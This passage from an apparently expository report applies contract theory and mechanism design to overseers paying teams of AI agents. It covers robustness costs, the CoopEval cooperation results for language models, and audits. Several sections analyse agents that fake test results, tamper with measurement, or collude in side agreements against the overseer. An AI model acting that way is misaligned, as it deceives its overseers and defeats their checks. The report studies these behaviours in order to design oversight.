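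The overseer in Dütting and colleagues' online contracts has much less to learn, because it already knows the agents' costs, what each could contribute and how likely each is to arrive. When agents' work overlaps, the policy behind the paper's guarantee hires each agent whose contribution exceeds a preset threshold, until the team is productive enough. It pays each agent twice what the agent would need to be willing to work if nobody else joined. An agent may still stop working when later arrivals duplicate its work, but only if its contribution falls by more than half. The idle agents therefore account for at most half of the hired team's potential output.

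If agents must decide immediately, the worst-case ratio of the ideal payoff to the overseer's payoff grows at least in proportion to log n / (log log n)², where n is the number of agents. For a somewhat wider class of tasks, the ratio grows without limit, though extremely slowly, even if agents can wait.

### Comparing mechanisms for language models

Language models can respond to a mechanism as soon as they are given a description of it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of mechanism across the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. In all four games, the players do better if everyone cooperates, but self-interest leads them not to cooperate.

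The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions. The mechanisms worked as follows:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners each round and see a new partner's record. In one version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
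- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them, and its choice depends on who else has done so.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments to each other that depend on their actions.

For mediation and contracts, the models wrote the proposals themselves and voted on which to use. In the scores below, 0 is the payoff if nobody cooperates and 1 is the payoff if everybody does.

| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
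|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps. No model changed its behaviour, so the column shows what might happen if users kept switching to the most successful models. Without a mechanism, this selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, but with a mechanism it mostly removed the models that played badly.

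Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under every kind of mechanism they tested, so the theory does not predict these differences. For reputation, the strongest version of their proof needs the longer records. Universal defection remains an equilibrium too, so the mechanisms achieve only partial implementation. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that models may find some mechanisms easier to understand than others. A contract states the new incentives outright, while a player using reputation has to interpret a history. The results for reputation support this, since longer records made cooperation less common. The models even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

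Tewolde notes that different designs could change the ranking. The margins of error for contracts and mediation also overlap, and the averages don't show how unequal the results were. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o scored 0.45. An overseer that wants weaker agents to take part would have to protect them from deals like these. Contracts that let agents reward each other for cooperating could also help them enforce a side agreement against the overseer.

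GPT-4o also sometimes randomised to "stay unpredictable" even when it recognised that one action was best whatever the others did. It is an old model, but an overseer should check that its agents reliably take such an action before relying on schemes that assume they will.

### Removing the mechanism

An overseer could stop using a mechanism after training if the agents kept behaving as intended without it, but none of these experiments tested whether they would. *CoopEval* found that models that cooperated under contracts usually defected without them, but the researchers only described the contracts to the models and did not train the models under them.

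If the agents keep learning after the payments stop, their behavior should depend on whether the intended outcome is an equilibrium without the payments. In the workspace, a vendor still gains by joining as long as the other joins at least 67% of the time. Vendors that adjust gradually should therefore stay, unlike the worst-case learners in Zhang and colleagues' proof. In the Coin Game, players would probably go back to taking each other's coins, because each coin would again be worth 0.2 to them.

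A model's parameters no longer change once training ends, so its behaviour depends more on whether it can tell that the rewards have stopped. The agents in Ivanov and colleagues' experiments see each contract before they act and learn to respond to its terms, so they would probably act selfishly at once if the overseer offered them nothing. If a reward was only a training signal that the model never saw, the model could not detect its absence, and the behaviour could last until someone retrained the model. The collaboration among OpenAI's agents may have carried over from training in this way.

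A direct test would train some agents with the contract visible to them and others with it hidden, then remove the contract and compare the agents' behaviour with learning switched on and off.

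## What robustness costs the overseer

The overseer's loss from robustness is its favourable payoff minus its guaranteed payoff. The favourable payoff is the most it can get from any mechanism if a convenient assumption holds, for example that agents reach the equilibrium it prefers. The guaranteed payoff is the most it can be sure of getting from any mechanism without that assumption. When a ratio is more useful, economists and computer scientists divide the favourable payoff by the guaranteed one.

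The two payoffs usually come from different mechanisms. In Carroll's first example they were 75 and 25, so robustness costs 50. If the agent takes the known action, the overseer gives up only 25 under the robust contract.

### Higher pay or less work

In Winter's three-agent example, the guarantee raises the total bonuses from 6 to 14. It costs the overseer at most 8, because the overseer can instead pay nothing and accept the one-in-eight chance that the project succeeds when everyone shirks.

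| Value of success | Favourable payoff | Guaranteed payoff | Cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| 16 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 8 |

If success is worth between about 7 and 16, an overseer that trusts the agents to play the good equilibrium should pay them all to work. An overseer that wants a guarantee should pay none of them, so it loses their work instead of paying higher bonuses.

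When efforts are complements, the ratio of the overseer's favourable payoff to its guaranteed payoff has no upper limit. With public bonuses, ten agents acting simultaneously and success worth 2,048, the favourable payoff is 2,028 and the guaranteed payoff is 2. If the agents instead work in sequence, see each other's work and think ahead, bonuses of 11.6 are enough and robustness costs the overseer nothing.

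Robustness can also require an overseer to give up some discretion. For example, a firm that withholds information from an agent because it might be misaligned also limits what the agent could achieve if it were aligned. Robustness can require more monitoring, with rewards large enough that the monitor will not take bribes. It may also require a less ambitious target, a smaller team or more computation.

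### Agents with several possible actions

Winter's agents only choose whether to work. In *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2024) let each agent take any combination of actions from its own list, where each action has a cost. The chance of success depends on all the agents' actions together, and the overseer promises each agent a share of the reward if the project succeeds. Every such contract has at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Dividing each agent's costs by its share of the reward, and subtracting the results from the chance of success, gives a quantity that rises whenever an agent changes its actions to its own advantage. This quantity can't rise for ever, so the agents must eventually reach a point where none of them gains by changing.

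The main results are for submodular rewards, where taking more actions never increases what a further action adds. This condition mostly rules out bad equilibria when each agent has one action, but not when agents have several. The following case uses the probabilities from an example by Dütting and colleagues but raises the second agent's cost. Success is worth 100. A writer can patch some code at a cost of 10 or rewrite it at a cost of 24, and a tester can test it at a cost of 4.

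| Work done | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Test only | 25% |
| Patch only | 43.75% |
| Patch and test | 56.25% |
| Rewrite only | 75% |
| Patch and rewrite | 87.5% |
| Rewrite and test | 100% |

With bonuses of 32 for the writer and 16 for the tester, a rewrite with a test is an equilibrium, and the overseer keeps 52. But a patch without a test is also an equilibrium. Testing adds 25 percentage points to a rewrite and only 12.5 to a patch, so the tester does not test a patch. Without a test, the writer gets 0.4375 × 32 − 10 = 4 from patching and 0.75 × 32 − 24 = 0 from rewriting. In this second equilibrium, the overseer keeps 22.75.

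If the overseer doubles the tester's bonus, testing is worthwhile even when the writer patches, and the overseer keeps 36. If it instead raises the writer's bonus to 44.8, rewriting is worthwhile even without a test, and the overseer keeps 39.2. Its best option is to drop the tester, offer the writer the 44.8 bonus and accept a lower, 75% chance of success, which leaves it 41.4. Robustness therefore costs the overseer 10.6 here. In the original example, the test costs almost nothing, so doubling the tester's bonus removes the bad equilibrium at almost no cost.

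Feldman describes submodular examples that are worse for the overseer. In these, the best contract has one equilibrium that is much better for the overseer than another, and no contract guarantees more than the payoff from the worse equilibrium.

### From one good equilibrium to a guarantee

Dütting and colleagues nevertheless prove that when rewards are submodular, some contract gives the overseer at least a fixed fraction of the favourable payoff in every equilibrium, however many agents and actions there are. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) extends this guarantee to every coarse correlated equilibrium, so it also covers the long-run behaviour of no-regret learners.

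The method starts from a contract with one good equilibrium, multiplies every agent's share by some number γ greater than 1, and adds a very small extra share. The argument then runs as follows:

1. In any coarse correlated equilibrium of the new contract, no agent would gain by always playing its part in the good equilibrium instead.
2. Suppose output were very low. With submodular rewards, the missing parts of the good equilibrium would then add a lot between them.
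3. Those parts were worth their cost at the old shares. At the new shares, their cost is at most 1/γ of what they brought the agents in the good equilibrium.
4. At least one agent would therefore gain by playing its part, which contradicts the first step. Output must average at least ½ × (1 − 1/γ) of its level in the good equilibrium.

Doubling the shares thus guarantees a quarter of the original output, or half if the agents reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The overseer also keeps a smaller fraction of that output. If the original shares add up to 10%, the best multiplier is about 3.2, which guarantees the overseer 23% of the original output, compared with the 90% it kept in the good equilibrium. If they add up to 25%, the best multiplier is 2, which guarantees the overseer 12.5%, compared with 75%.

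When the original shares are large, the overseer can't multiply them by much, so the proofs use contracts that pay fewer agents, sometimes only one.

These bounds are very cautious. For the writer and the tester, whose shares add up to 48%, multiplying the shares guarantees the overseer only 4.7, while the direct calculation gives a contract that guarantees 41.4. An overseer with a few agents should therefore check the possible contracts one by one. The theorems are more useful for large teams, where they show that the overseer's loss from robustness need not keep growing as the team grows.

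A separate theorem in the same paper bounds how much an overseer could gain if agents followed its recommendations to randomise or coordinate their choices. For submodular rewards, the proof implies that the overseer's payoff would be at most 112 times what it gets from the best contract and equilibrium without randomising, though the true limit may be much lower. The result also covers XOS rewards, where output is the highest total among several plans, each of which gives every action a fixed value. Suppose one plan gives agent X a value of 10 and another gives Y and Z a value of 8 each. If X is already working, Y adds nothing alone, but Y and Z together add 6. Some actions can therefore behave like complements under XOS rewards, and the overseer loses its guarantee.

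| How contributions combine | Possible gain from randomising or coordinating | Can a contract always guarantee a fixed fraction? |
|---|---|---|
| Submodular | At most a constant factor | Yes |
| XOS | At most a constant factor | No |
| Subadditive (two groups never produce more together than separately) | Can grow at least with the square root of the number of agents | No |
| Complements, one action per agent | None | No |

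Some of an overseer's losses have causes other than robustness. Because it cannot see what agents do, even its favourable payoff may be far below the total surplus the project could create. For subadditive rewards, Dütting and colleagues show that the favourable payoff is at least 1/m of that surplus, where m is the number of possible actions. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the best contract for submodular rewards, even when each agent has only one action, so computational limits cause a further loss.

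### Aiming for less

If a guarantee makes each unit of work more expensive, the overseer may do better to ask for less work. This applies to the government in Li's model, which subsidises a domestic firm but has no contract with the firm's foreign competitor. In a scaled version of Li's market, the price exceeds the unit cost by 105 minus total output. Without a subsidy, each firm produces 35 units.

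Suppose the government wants the domestic firm to produce 49 units, and the firm's alternative is to stay at 35. If the firm expects its competitor to cut back to 28, a subsidy of 98 is enough. If it expects the competitor to stay at 35, the subsidy must be 196. The government can guarantee an output of 49 for 147 by offering a subsidy for every level in between. With these subsidies, the domestic firm gains by producing slightly more than 35 even if its competitor doesn't react. The competitor's best response is to cut back slightly, which makes a further increase more attractive. Both firms can follow this reasoning to the end, so neither produces the intermediate amounts. But at each step the government can reduce the subsidy only for cutbacks it has already secured, which is why the guarantee costs more than 98.

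| Policy | Domestic output | Subsidy | Government's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the good equilibrium | 49 | 98 | 122.5 |
| Guarantee the same output | 49 | 147 | 73.5 |
| Guarantee the most profitable output | 45 | 75 | 87.5 |

The net gain is the extra value to buyers minus production costs and the subsidy. Robustness costs the government 35, and would cost 49 if it did not lower its target.

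Li proves that the best robust target never gives the agent stronger incentives to act, before payments, than the best target under the favourable assumption. If the actions of the agent and the outsider are always complements or always substitutes, the agent also does no more under the robust target. In mixed cases it may do more. For example, a platform that rewards high-quality creators but has no contract with their imitators might encourage the creators to produce too much, because the resulting competition weakens their incentives and reduces what the platform must pay for its guarantee.

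An overseer that wants a guarantee may also prefer to hide its contract from the outsider. The outsider then cannot react to the contract, so the overseer no longer has to overcome its agent's doubts about that reaction. Li finds that secrecy can leave the overseer strictly better off, for instance if it cares only about its own agent's action and only one outcome is stable. An overseer that can rely on its preferred equilibrium never gains from secrecy.

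### Changing the size of the team

Overseers can also respond to difficult conditions by using fewer agents. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, analyses an overseer that sees only a team's total output, measured with random error. The variance of the error grows faster than the team's size. Each agent gets a fixed payment plus a reward for each unit of measured output. Ray assumes that agents dislike variation in their pay, even though they are software, because a very low payoff could exhaust an agent's budget and shut it down. A larger reward makes agents work harder, but the overseer must also compensate them for the extra risk.

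Suppose a unit of output is worth 1 and the variance of the error grows with the square of the number of agents, n. The best reward is then 1/(1 + kn²), where k rises with the size of the errors, the agents' dislike of risk and their cost of effort. If k is 0.01, the best team has ten agents and the best reward is 0.5. If the error variance quadruples, k rises to 0.04. An overseer that keeps all ten agents should then cut the reward to 0.2, and its profit falls by 60%. Its profit falls by only 50% if it halves the team and leaves the reward at 0.5.

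The reward stays exactly the same only if the agents are identical and the variance is proportional to some power of team size. Otherwise it changes, but less than with a fixed team. For example, if the variance is proportional to eⁿ − 1 and errors grow enough to shrink the best team from three agents to two, the reward falls from 0.68 to 0.57, whereas with a fixed team of three it would fall to 0.31.

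The overseer could also pay a supervising agent to reduce the errors. When variance grows with the square of team size, Ray's formulas imply that a supervisor is worthwhile only if it allows a team more than twice as large.

Ray's agents have no coordination problem because each agent's best effort does not depend on what the others do. When efforts are complements, a smaller team has a further advantage. The figures below show the total bonuses if fewer agents split Winter's three tasks.

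| Agents | Working is an equilibrium | Working is the only equilibrium | Cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 7.33 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 3.43 | 3.43 | 0 |

Using a single agent removes the need for agents to doubt each other. But an agent that tests its own code may miss its own mistakes, and it can do serious damage alone. An overseer should therefore assign tasks that depend on each other to the same agent, except that any task meant to check another should go to a different agent.

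### Rewards that cost nothing to give

In many of the models, most of these costs disappear for a developer that trains its own agents, because it can assign a training reward of 8 as easily as one of 2. In Carroll's example, the developer could reward the agent with 100 times its output. The agent would then switch from the known action, which produces 100, only to one that produces at least 99.75. The cost of robustness would fall from 50 to at most 0.25.

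In practice, the agent may waste the developer's computing time. Suppose success is worth 20 to the developer, in units of computing time, and the agent's bonus is 100. The agent will spend 9 units to raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points, although the improvement is worth only 2 to the developer. The developer can limit the agent's computing budget, but then it has to decide how much computing each task needs, a judgment it may have wanted to leave to the agent.

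Because larger rewards also encourage faked results, the developer may have to remove tools or permissions that the agent needs for honest work. The developer could easily lose more from the agent's reduced discretion and output than from giving a bonus. The objection is therefore strongest for tasks where the developer can measure results accurately and an agent cannot tamper with the measurement.

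An overseer that uses agents without training them must reward them with something else, such as money or computing time, and the agents or their owners must believe that it can deliver. Suppose nobody believes that the firm can pay more than 10 in total. Winter's public bonuses of 8, 4 and 2 exceed this limit, as do the first two alone. With simultaneous work, the firm can then guarantee only that one agent works, which gives a 25% chance of success. It can still afford the bonuses totaling 6 that make full work an equilibrium, so under this limit it gets robustness by accepting lower output instead of paying more.

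Feldman describes a general measure of such losses, the "price of frugality", for XOS rewards and agents with one action each. If total payments cannot exceed a share B of the reward, the overseer's loss grows roughly in proportion to 1/B, so halving the limit can double the loss.

### Two demands on one contract

An overseer may want protection against several dangers at once, and the combined loss need not equal the sum of the separate losses. For submodular rewards, Feldman reports that an efficient algorithm can find a contract within a constant factor of the best if the overseer has a limited budget or if each agent has several possible actions, but if both are true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any finite factor. This difficulty disappears if the rewards satisfy "gross substitutes", a condition stricter than submodularity that the writer and tester example does not meet.

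Demands can also conflict in a team small enough to check by hand. Suppose any of Winter's three agents can fake the trial run at a cost of k, and that faking it gets everyone a bonus, whatever work they did. If each bonus is 2 and an agent's colleagues both work, the agent gets its bonus whether it works or fakes. It therefore works if k is more than 1, the cost of working.

To rule out the equilibrium in which everyone shirks, the overseer must also make one agent, A, willing to work alone, which takes a bonus of 8. Working alone then gives A 0.25 × 8 − 1 = 1, while faking gives it 8 − k. If k is less than 7, there is an equilibrium in which A fakes and the others shirk. A larger bonus makes faking more attractive, and a smaller one would not make A work alone. So if k is between 1 and 7, the overseer can prevent faking in the good equilibrium, or remove the shirking equilibrium when faking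 is impossible, but no public bonuses for simultaneous work can do both, even if rewards are free.

The overseer must also guard against side agreements. The agents together spend 3 on honest work, but a single fake earns all their bonuses, so they gain by agreeing to fake if k is less than 3.

| What the overseer wants | Total bonuses | Faking must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Working is an equilibrium | 6 | 1 |
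| No side agreement to fake is worthwhile either | 6 | 3 |
| Working is the only equilibrium, with simultaneous work | 14 | 7 |
| Working is the only credible equilibrium, in sequence | 4.48 | 1.75 |

An overseer that makes faking cost more than 7 therefore needs no extra spending to deal with side agreements to fake. It could use tests that the agents cannot predict, or audit results and withhold the bonus from any agent it catches faking. If faking costs only 1.5, the audits would have to catch at least 69% of fakes for the bonuses of 8, 4 and 2 to work.

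Having the agents act in sequence lowers both the bonuses and the required cost of faking. The threshold of 1.75 comes from the last agent, C. If faking costs less than that, C prefers to fake after seeing both earlier agents shirk. Those two can foresee this, so they shirk and let C's faking earn their bonuses.
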